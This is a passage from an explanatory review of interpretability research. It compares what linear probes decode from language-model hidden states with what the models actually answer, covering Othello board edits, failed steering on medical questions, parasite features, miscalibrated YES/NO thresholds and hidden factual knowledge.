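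The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from only six features, and the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738. BERT's hidden states contain only 768 numbers, so removing grammatical relations left almost nothing, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence for the same point because it doesn't depend on comparing features.

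Even that result holds only for the last layer, just before the output readout, where Elazar and colleagues had made their edits. In another experiment, they hid each word so that BERT had to guess it from context, and they also removed features from earlier layers. This time, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers made BERT's guesses somewhat worse. BERT may use the boundaries there and merely retain them in later layers. Removing coarse parts of speech hurt most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could decode them accurately only towards the last layers.

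When the words were hidden, the errors were also what one would expect if BERT had lost part-of-speech information. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. Knowing the part of speech nearly identifies a missing determiner but leaves thousands of candidates for a missing noun. In a sample of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times afterwards.

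The method removes only what linear probes can find and anything correlated with it. Later layers can also rebuild a removed feature. When the word was visible and the experimenters removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

### A board inside a list of moves

Erasing directions shows that something in them mattered. Replacing one value with another allows a more specific prediction, and the clearest example is the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours, and a disc can change colour many times.

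Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer with eight layers and 512 numbers per hidden state on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as A4 or H6, with no mention of a board, colours or rules. After training, the model's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because a second copy trained on games with only three of the four possible opening moves still had an illegal top choice only 0.02% of the time.

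The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best linear probe misclassified 20.4% of the squares, not much better than the 26.7% for a linear probe on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7%. On the untrained network, the same kind of probe misclassified at least 25.4%, so the low error on the trained network cannot be explained by the probe computing the board from traces of the moves.

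To edit the board, they ran the probe's training the other way round. They held the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the hidden state x in small steps until the probe reported the board they wanted:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's loss with the desired board as the correct answer, and α is the step size. They edited the hidden state for the latest move at layer 4, let the model compute the next layer, edited the result, and repeated this up to the top layer.

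If the edit turns one white disc black, the rules determine which moves become legal and which become illegal. If N moves are legal on the edited board, the model's N highest-scoring moves should be those N. Li and colleagues counted each legal move missing from this group, and each illegal move in it, as an error. Across 1,000 edits to boards that can occur in play, the model averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each illegal move in the group displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and at most 6 in 100 edits produced any errors.

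In another 1,000 cases, no sequence of legal moves could produce the edited board. The average error was even lower, at 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit. The model produced the right moves for boards that could never have come up in its training, so the edits did more than swap one familiar game for another.

The linear probes had done poorly because of the labels they were trained to predict. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy on the same model, compared with about 75% for a linear probe for black and white.

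This is the XOR problem from the two-bit example. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. A linear probe that cannot combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is could still identify the empty squares, about 53% of the total, and guess the colour of the rest. Its accuracy would be about 76%, close to what the linear probes achieved.

The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the hidden state at each layer. This reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello moves and found that these also learned the board layout, so that finding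 is not limited to one small model.

However, the model may not always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues applied the output readout to each layer and found that, from about the middle of the game, the legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the board still worked at that stage, with an average error of 0.11, compared with 1.99 without them. The model seems to have more than one route to its answer, so a successful edit to the board doesn't show that the answer normally depends on the board alone.

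### Medical errors that steering did not correct

Steering did much less for models that answer medical questions. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Each model answered 10,178 questions ten times, writing out its reasoning. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if it was longer than 200 tokens and the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. Over 99% of wrong answers met the length requirement, so the label in effect picks out errors on questions the model usually gets right. These errors made up 31.0% of Llama's wrong answers and 15.8% of Qwen's.

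The main probe read Llama's hidden state at the last token, after the model had finished its answer. It distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only modestly better than the 66.7% from always choosing the more common label. It identified just 34% of the overthinking errors, and its accuracy averaged over the two classes was 62.3%. Another probe separated overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. Both signals are statistically reliable, but neither probe is nearly as accurate as those for the Othello board.

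Liu then tried to use the signal to correct the models' answers. Llama answered 1,273 new questions while Liu added directions to its hidden states. These directions came from the difference between the average hidden states of correct and wrong answers, or from the weights of probes. Liu tested 29 configurations, which varied the direction, layer and strength, and none reliably improved accuracy. In the main test, accuracy changed by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Nine configurations on Qwen changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. Moving Llama's hidden states towards the average correct answer, along a direction common to all types of error, lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

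Faulty code or weak edits don't explain these results. With the same code, Liu raised the number of refusals on 50 borderline requests from 4 to as many as 9. In the medical runs that Liu examined in full, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, but it corrected no more answers than it made wrong.

Liu's explanation is that the direction for overthinking overlaps heavily with directions the model needs to answer at all. Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions made little difference on average in a smaller test on 300 questions. Liu acknowledges that the drop could mean either that the error signal shares its direction with useful computation or that correct reasoning depends on that direction itself.

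Timing may be just as important. A probe for overthinking scored 54.4% at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and guessing gives 50%. Most of the signal therefore arises while the model writes its answer. The probe may be detecting traces of an error that has already happened, and erasing those traces would not undo the error. Directions taken from the end of the prompt did no better.

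A fixed direction also cannot specify which answer is right. In Othello, each edit gave a particular square a particular value, and the rules of the game determined the consequences. Liu's directions concerned error in general, so they did not favour option B over option D on a given question. An edit that depends on the hidden state can use information about the particular question. Liu trained a small network to move overthinking states towards the average correct state, and accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7% (p = 0.025). The edit corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. The gain is small, given that accuracy without steering varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run.

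People could still use the decoded information to filter the model's answers. When Liu discarded the 40% of test answers that a correctness probe rated least reliable, accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, which was 5.5 percentage points higher than on the full set.

### Why steering can fail on a feature the model uses

Editing tests can easily miss a feature that matters if they change too few layers. An experimenter who edited the Othello model at only one layer might have concluded that it did not use the board state. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc at layer 5, but the next layer reversed the edit because later layers also draw on information that the edit had not changed. The flip lasted only when they repeated it at further layers. Nanda and colleagues also found that their edits worked only if they covered enough layers.

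*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* reports a failure that could have this cause. A linear probe can read from the robot model's hidden states how much of a task remains. The experimenters shifted the states at layer 0 to raise the probe's estimate of progress, but the robot's actions did not become more like those of a later stage. Probes at the following layers did not detect the shift. Since the edit did not survive beyond layer 0, the experiment reveals little about how later layers use progress.

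The direction can also be wrong even if the probe is perfect. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, h₁ = f + n and h₂ = n, where f is the feature being probed and n is something else the model needs. A probe with weights (1, −1) computes h₁ − h₂ and recovers f exactly. The right edit to raise f by 1 is to add (1, 0). The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 is (½, −½), which also lowers h₂ by ½, so any later step that reads n from h₂ gets the wrong value. The best direction for reading a feature can differ from the best direction for changing it when the same components also encode something else.

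Walsh and Barkett (2026) ran into a similar difficulty in *Representation Without Control*, with a feature from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, than after a loss they have settled. Walsh and Barkett used 756 pairs of prompts to compute the difference between Gemma 3 4B's average hidden states for settled and paper outcomes. At layer 18, this direction also separated new prompts of the two kinds. They then steered along it while the model chose how much to bet or invest. The median change in the stake was zero at every steering strength, and the average stake rose slightly whichever way they steered.

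Steering's failure to change Gemma's bets is only weak evidence that they don't depend on the distinction between settled and paper outcomes. Steering also had little effect when Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether each outcome was settled or on paper. In that test, which used a closely related direction, a strong push towards "settled" raised the share of that answer only from 14.0% to 19.8%. Without steering, the model classified 52.0% of the scenarios correctly, which is close to chance. So the model could hardly use the distinction even to answer a direct question about it, although the distinction was decodable.

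### When steering creates the link it seems to find

A successful edit shows that something in the model responded, but not necessarily that the model normally uses the edited feature. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit itself can create the connection between the feature and the output. The paper distinguishes discriminative directions, which separate inputs according to some feature, from steering directions, which change the output when an experimenter moves the hidden state along them. A single direction may do both if the model uses the feature. A parasite feature joins a discriminative direction to a steering direction that it isn't connected to in the model's normal operation.

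Their example is an invented grammar rule in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". A competent model of English doesn't follow this rule, but its hidden states may still distinguish men from women, and they contain a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

Let the first number in a simplified hidden state stand for gender, with −1 for the man and 1 for the woman. Let the second control the verb, with −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". The man's state is (−1, −1) and the woman's is (1, −1), since both subjects are singular. Copying only the gender from her state into his gives (1, −1), and the verb is still "is". But an edit can measure the difference along one direction, d, and add it along another, u:

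h_new = h_man + (d · (h_woman − h_man)) u

With d = (1, 0) and u = (1, 1), the measured difference is 2 and the new state is (1, 1). The model now outputs "are". If both sentences are about men, the difference is 0 and the edit changes nothing. These are the results we would see if gender controlled the verb, although the model contains no such rule.

Researchers can produce this result unintentionally. Distributed alignment search, a standard method for finding features, learns new coordinates for the hidden states, chosen so that swapping one coordinate between two runs changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the two directions exist and separate the states clearly enough, a linear change of coordinates can always connect them. In the language model Pythia-1b, their search found coordinates that made gender control the verb.

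That result is hard to believe, but their other main case is more plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store the carried 1 as a separate feature. The search found an edit that appeared to switch the carried 1 on or off, changing the answer by 10. Yet removing the two directions involved lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Sutter and colleagues note that other parts of the network could have compensated. More tellingly, the same search could make the carried 1 change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with a success rate of at least 96.6%, even though no sensible method of addition works like that.

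The Othello result is much less vulnerable to this problem. The parasite experimenters trained the edit to produce the output they wanted, whereas the Othello experimenters trained the probes only to predict the board and separately tested the effect on legal moves. Sutter and colleagues speculate that a probe's direction could still steer an unrelated output by coincidence. In Othello, that coincidence would have to recur on square after square and agree with the rules each time, even on impossible boards.

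A further check is to see where the unedited states lie on the maps of edited states. For genuine agreement between subject and verb, the states for sentences with singular subjects already lie in the region where the model outputs singular verbs, and those for sentences with plural subjects lie in the region for plural verbs. In the parasite cases, both groups of states lie in a neutral region between the two outputs, and only the edit moves them out.

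## Logical conclusions: a correct verdict lost at the output

Editing a hidden state tests whether later computation responds to it. Measuring the information at several points on the way to the output can also help explain a gap between a probe and a model's answers, by showing where the information is lost. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) did this in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* with a small model judging logical arguments. They traced most of the loss to the last step, where a score becomes a YES or a NO.

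### A model that always answers YES

The 600 arguments combined 30 logical structures, each 8 to 16 steps long, with 20 topics. The model received an argument's premises and a candidate conclusion, and had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Each argument appeared once with a valid conclusion and once with an invalid one, for a total of 1,200 trials.

Each invalid conclusion differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. In 527 of them, the change reversed a claim, as adding "not" would. Others swapped the things a sentence was about. For example, if the valid conclusion was that an application builds and a module counts as tested, the invalid one could be that the module builds and the application counts as tested. Another 503 invalid conclusions were generated by fixed rules, in case the language model that wrote the first 600 had left recognizable traces in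 them.

Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also answered YES to the 503 extra questions. The researchers then trained a linear probe on the model's hidden states for 29 of the structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this until every structure had been the test structure. The probe reached an AUC of 0.964 and classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly.

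Some of that success came from the text rather than from logic. Word overlap between a conclusion and its premises gave an AUC of 0.759, and a general-purpose text encoder reached 0.642. A harder control removed the premises from the same model's prompt. A probe on the resulting hidden states still reached 0.817, probably because many of the negated sentences sound implausible on their own. The clearest evidence of logical checking comes from 46 conclusions that swapped who did what, where the probe's AUC was 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them. The overall figure of 0.964 therefore overstates how well the hidden states encode validity itself.

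The one-word answer format also matters because it removes surface clues to correctness, such as an answer's length and completeness. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, a classifier given only ten such features predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the classifier's AUC under strict grading was 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe.

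### Four margins

When a model has to choose between YES and NO, a positive margin produces a YES. Suppose four conclusions have the following margins:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer | Margin minus 4.5 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 6 | YES | 1.5 | YES |
| Valid | 5 | YES | 0.5 | YES |
| Invalid | 4 | YES | −0.5 | NO |
| Invalid | 3 | YES | −1.5 | NO |

Both valid conclusions have larger margins than both invalid ones, so the AUC is 1.0. But all four margins are positive, so the model answers YES every time and is right half the time. Subtracting 4.5 from each margin preserves the ranking and makes all four answers correct. The margins average 4.5 with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the average is about 4 standard deviations above the decision threshold of zero.

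Qwen3-0.6B's margins had the same problem. All 1,200 were positive, and their mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, yet they ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. To correct the answers, the researchers fitted a new threshold for YES on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth, which raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%.

A short calculation shows why it rose no further. If the margins for valid and invalid conclusions follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible threshold gives

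accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An AUC of 0.887 gives an accuracy of about 80%. The probe's AUC of 0.964 gives 90%, which is also what the probe achieved. So of the 40 percentage points between the model and the probe, the threshold accounts for about 31 and the margin's weaker ranking for the other 9.

The right threshold can't be determined from a single question. Placing it at the median margin worked as well as fitting it, but only because exactly half of the conclusions were valid. A standard method that estimates the offset from meaningless placeholder inputs reached only 55.9%. A threshold fitted to one wording of the prompt gave between 63% and 83% on other wordings. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which signals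 rank cases well within a scenario but their threshold does not carry over to new scenarios.

Worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect as the fitted threshold. With four examples, the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy reached 81.9%. The examples hardly improved the ranking, with the AUC rising from 0.880 to 0.893 on the 1,120 trials in this test. They did more than subtract a constant from the margins, though, because the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.79 rather than 1. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins could have reached that accuracy, so the reasoning must have improved the ranking as well.

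### Larger models and other prompts

Villuri and colleagues repeated the measurements on larger models from the same family. "Forced choice" in the table means that only the scores for YES and NO count, whereas in a free answer the model can write anything.

| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Positive margins | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
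| Forced choice, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Free answer, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Fitted threshold, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The two larger models hardly needed a new threshold. The 8B model did worse than the 4B model on free answers because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. It was right on 93.7% of the rest.

The offset also depends on the prompt. The researchers tested five models with different wordings, answer labels and option orders. In the 90 combinations whose labels had a natural meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), and was at chance beyond about two standard deviations. This is partly arithmetic, because a badly placed threshold must lower accuracy if the ranking stays the same. The ranking did stay nearly the same, which is the more informative finding. The AUC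 of Phi-3.5-mini's margins, for example, varied only from 0.954 to 0.968 across its 18 combinations.

The 0.6B model already leaned toward YES before any training on human preferences, which tends to reward agreement and might otherwise explain all the YES answers. Its margins averaged 2.6 standard deviations above zero before such training. Other models and tasks show the opposite bias. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether it would be wise to use a certain tool in a certain situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Of the 21 models whose threshold they could estimate well, 18 said Yes too rarely. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, erred in opposite directions.

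Dong and colleagues use the terms of signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer distinguishes two kinds of case (sensitivity) from how readily the observer gives one answer (criterion). They moved the criterion by steering, then made the change permanent by training models to imitate their steered copies. Moving the criterion can raise accuracy without improving sensitivity or the model's ranking of cases. In their tests, moving the criterion towards Yes raised accuracy in models that had said Yes too rarely and lowered accuracy in models that had said Yes too often.

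### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues compare the AUC of the margin with the AUC of a probe to distinguish three possible reasons why a model's answers carry no information. They treat the probe's AUC as an estimate of the V-information available to a linear reader.

| Regime | Probe AUC | Margin AUC | Predicted remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold |
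| Concealed | High | Near 0.5 | Access to hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Low | None |

Qwen3-0.6B's logical verdicts were mostly miscalibrated and slightly concealed, because the probe's AUC exceeded the margin's by 0.076. At 8B the difference was only 0.008. The earlier example with two coin flips was purely concealment, because the readout gave no weight to the product ab.

The predicted remedy for concealment seems too narrow, because a different prompt or a chain of reasoning may also make the information affect the margin. The 0.6B model's gain from extended reasoning is consistent with this.

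To test whether their method can also detect when information is absent, the researchers built a second task. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows a list of moves, and a candidate answer gives its final position. Each false position was the true end of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone did not reveal whether the answer was correct. A probe without access to the path scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, so there was little information to detect. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704. This looks more like partial concealment than miscalibration because, by the formula above, a margin AUC of 0.587 would give an accuracy of only about 56% even at the best threshold.

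"Absent" here means that a linear probe does not detect the information. A model can still use information that a linear probe barely detects, as the network trained on modular division did.

The three regimes also leave out the possibility that information reaches the output with its sign reversed, which Villuri and colleagues themselves came across. When the model had to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one, the AUC of the 4B model's margins fell as low as 0.03. At that value, the margins ranked almost every pair in the wrong order, which no threshold can correct.

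Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found reversed rankings with ordinary answer words too. Six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts, as one would expect from a bad threshold. But the post-trained Qwen3-8B's margins generally ranked human newspaper articles as more AI-like than AI ones, with a sensitivity of −1.01, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.24. A bad threshold cannot cause this reversal, because an offset shifts the margins of all texts equally. Probes separated the two kinds of article well in every model.

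The likely cause is that the answers relied on the wrong cues. On short chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI authorship, but the AI messages in that collection used more verbs. Sixteen labelled examples improved the ranking of these messages in 8 of 11 conditions. The cues also vary more between collections than the probe scores suggest. In the models where Laubrock tested this, a probe trained on the newspaper articles ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. A model that uses the same cues for every text could therefore do well on one collection and badly on another.

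Concealment may be more common in multiple-choice questions. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, compared the directions in hidden states that indicate the correct option with those that indicate the option the model will choose. Across eight benchmarks, the gap between probes and answers was larger when the two sets of directions diverged more. Aligning a state's coordinates on the second set with those on the first improved accuracy. This edit can change both the ranking of the options and any bias towards particular ones, so its success alone doesn't show how much of the gap an offset would explain.

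Many reported gaps cannot be placed in any regime, because the researchers compared a probe only with finished answers. *Structured but Silent* is one example. It also reports that classifiers using only a query's text got all three of the query's labels right for 83% to 86% of queries, so part of the probes' 94% may depend little on the language model.

### Who leaves when John promises Mary to leave?

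Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, add a measurement between the probe and the answer. Their sentences test a point of grammar called control. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. Picking the nearest noun therefore gives the right answer for "told" and the wrong one for "promised". Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022), in *The Curious Case of Control*, cite a 1969 experiment in which children between 5 and 10 regularly made this mistake. Most of the language models they tested made the opposite mistake, treating "told" like "promised".

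The researchers wrote 48 items in English, Chinese and German, half of each type, and made three measurements:

- **Behaviour:** they compared the model's probabilities for the two names as answers to a question, or for two paraphrases of the sentence.
- **Output readout:** they applied the logit lens at every layer and kept the score from the best one.
- **Probe:** they trained linear probes on hidden states from the two names, the verb after "to", or combinations of these, and kept the best score over all layers and inputs.

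In all seven models, average behaviour scored no higher than the readout, and the readout no higher than the probe. That ordering is partly built in, since the behaviour score is an average over two formats while the other two are the best of many attempts. The results for "promised" sentences alone are more revealing:

| Measurement, 24 "promised" items | Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | Qwen3-14B Instruct |
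|---|---|---|
| Question | 25.0% | 79.2% |
| Paraphrase | 50.0% | 58.3% |
| Two formats, averaged over option order | 50.0% and 64.6% | 93.8% and 95.8% |
| Best probe | 90.3% | 100% |
| Probe on verbs absent from its training | 47.2% | 97.2% |

The most striking gap is between the 14B model's 58.3% on paraphrases and the probe's 100%. Lu and colleagues attribute it to a preference for surface shortcuts at the output. They reject the order of the options as an explanation because the 0.6B model still did poorly when they averaged over both orders. But the same averaging raised the 14B model's accuracy to at least 93.8%, closing most of the gap. Another scoring method, without the averaging, gave 50.0%, so the result depends heavily on how the model is tested.

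A preference for the nearest noun is a kind of offset. If the margin is the score for Mary minus the score for John, a constant push towards Mary would help on every "told" sentence and hurt on every "promised" one. The 14B model got 95.8% of the "told" paraphrases right. If its margins for the two sentence types follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold midway between them would give about 83% on both types, compared with its actual average of 77%. An offset between the names would explain some of the errors, and an offset between the option positions could explain many of the rest. Lu and colleagues report accuracies but no AUC for the margin, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the gap is miscalibration and how much is concealment.

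The probe scores also call for caution because each of the 24 items is worth more than 4 percentage points, and the 14B model's score is the best of about 200 probes (40 layers times five kinds of input). If 200 independent probes guessed, the best would typically get 18 or 19 of 24 items right. Picking the best probe can't plausibly explain a perfect score, but memorized verbs might, because all eight German "promised" sentences use the same verb. The researchers therefore tested probes on verbs left out of the training data. The 14B model's probe passed with 97.2%, although the probe that had scored 100% used a different input and fell to 88.9%. The 0.6B model's probe dropped to 47.2%, so it had mostly learned which answer went with each verb instead of decoding who leaves, much like the word-to-tag lookup that control tasks expose.

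Patching suggests that timing also matters. The experimenters patched in hidden states from other sentences and measured how much more often this corrected an error when the donor sentence had the right answer than when it had the wrong one. The difference was largest at or near the probe's best layer in two base models, and about ten layers later in the two instruction-tuned models. The largest difference was 37 percentage points, in the 0.6B model. Steering that model along the probe's direction corrected no errors.

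### A readout that is still learning

The output readout is a set of learned weights, so its ability to express a feature can also change during pretraining. If h is the last hidden state and w the readout's weights for a token, the token's score changes between two points in training by

Δscore = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term comes from the hidden state, the second from the readout and the third from both changing together. A model that starts to give correct answers may therefore have encoded the information earlier. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the hidden state from changes in the readout by keeping a hidden state fixed and applying a readout from another point in training. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". Applying the final model's readout to the same hidden state gives "are"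 a higher score than "is".

After 512 of Pythia-6.9B's 143,000 training steps, a probe distinguished singular from plural subjects with 93% accuracy, while the model's own readout was 50% accurate at choosing between "is" and "are". By step 2,000, both were 100% accurate. The Pythia models' readouts change most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training.

A slow readout is only part of the explanation. At step 512, the best readout taken from any other intermediate point scored 49%, no better than the model's own, so the hidden states also had to change before a readout could use them. The test counts only which word scores higher, and a model that always preferred "is" would get 50%. A probe with a freely chosen cut-off can correct for such a preference, so some of the early gap between probe and model could be a constant offset toward one word.

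To test the readout's role more directly, the researchers trained small models (31 million parameters) that differed only in how fast the readout learned. The task was to predict how common the next word would be. When the readout learned at normal or four times normal speed, the gap between probe and output closed by step 1,024. At a quarter of normal speed, it closed by step 2,048. Final performance was nearly the same in all settings. They ran each setting only once, and the readout makes up a much larger share of small models than of large ones, so the size of the effect may be different in large models.

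Some gaps between the probe's accuracy and the model's remained at the end of training. For the fully trained Pythia-6.9B, a probe always identified the right verb form after phrases such as "The author that admires the senators", but the model preferred the right form (here, "likes" over "like") in only 75% of cases.

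## Facts and number sizes: do internal states know more than answers show?

A choice between "like" and "likes" has two options, but a factual question can have thousands of possible answers. A single answer reveals little about how the model ranks the others. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore measure a model's knowledge of a question by scoring many answers and counting how often a correct one outscores an incorrect one:

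K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe yields a higher K than every score based on outputs. K is similar to AUC but compares only answers to the same question, so detecting which questions are hard doesn't raise a probe's K.

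### One bus, five answers

In one example, the question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B and the probe scored two correct answers and three incorrect ones.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
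| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| **K** | | 2/6 | 3/6 | 6/6 |

Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs. When answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" beats "BMW Group" and "BMW engines", while "Volvo Buses" comes last, so K is 2/6. For the next column, the model read the question with a proposed answer and labeled the answer correct or incorrect. "Volvo Buses" now beats two incorrect answers and "Volvo" beats one. The tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" doesn't count, so K is 3/6. The probe, which reads the hidden state after the model has processed the question and answer, ranks all six pairs correctly, so K is 6/6. The published example has a fourth incorrect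 answer, Stellantis, which changes the three results to 3/8, 5/8 and 8/8.

All the probe's scores are below 0.5, so it would reject all five answers at the usual cut-off. Like AUC, K is unaffected by such threshold errors.

### Answers that never appear in 1,000 attempts

The full study used about 1,700 questions per model about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and had another language model label them. For the 64% of questions where the model had not produced the reference answer, they added it.

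The probe's K was higher than the best output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. It was 40% higher on average, with gaps of 57% for Gemma 2 9B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. In a smaller test of Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question, the probe's K was 12.5% higher. These are relative differences, so a gap of 40% could mean a K of 0.7 instead of 0.5.

The probe scored 64.0% on a balanced set of answers, which is clearly better than guessing, but it misjudged more than a third of them. It did not simply learn the facts from its training data. Its training questions shared no subjects or answers with the test questions, and classifiers trained on the text alone scored between 49.1% and 50.9%.

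The most surprising cases are those in which the model never wrote a correct answer. All 1,000 samples were wrong for 56% of the questions. For some of these, making up 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one. In most of those cases (7.2% of all questions), the model's probability of writing the reference answer was also below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training after pretraining may concentrate probability on one answer and make other plausible answers very rare, but they did not test this.

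### Is 5.7 × 10² larger than 580?

Numerical answers can show a similar gap. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) fits linear models to hidden states using a few dozen labelled examples, and finds that they often estimate economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers, especially for less common statistics. The method can also beat the written answers when it learns from other statistics and has no labels for the one being estimated, so the improvement may not come only from labelled examples teaching the linear model the right scale.

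In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) studied a simpler task, in which the prompt contains everything needed for the answer. They asked models which of two numbers is larger when only one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation.

To test whether hidden states encode the size of a number, researchers trained a linear regression to predict the number's logarithm from the hidden state at its last token. For Mistral-7B, the median error was about 2.3% of the number's value on artificial prompts and 19.06% on text from scientific papers. The encoding is less general than the results on artificial prompts suggest. A regression trained on ordinary decimals was much less accurate on numbers in scientific notation, and vice versa.

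An error of 2.3% is too large for comparing 570 with 580, which differ by less than 2%. Comparisons based on the two estimated sizes were no better than guessing when the numbers were within about 15% of each other. But the hidden state at the end of the prompt also encodes which number is larger. A linear classifier trained on that state to identify the larger number was right at least 93.5% of the time in every model. In four of the seven models, it was much more accurate on close pairs than comparisons based on the estimated sizes, which suggests that those models had already compared the numbers.

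| Measurement, seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer, one example in the prompt | 57.3% | 50.0–70.0% |
| Probe | 96.4% | 93.5–98.9% |
| Model's answer after ordinary fine-tuning | 91.6% | 84.1–96.4% |
| Model's answer after fine-tuning with the probe's loss | 94.8% | 89.7–99.3% |

The models' answers were far less accurate than the probes. Part of this gap may be a threshold error, since Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, whatever the values. More examples in the prompt also improved the answers. Larger models were more accurate to begin with, and GPT-4.1 was right 94.19% of the time with one example.

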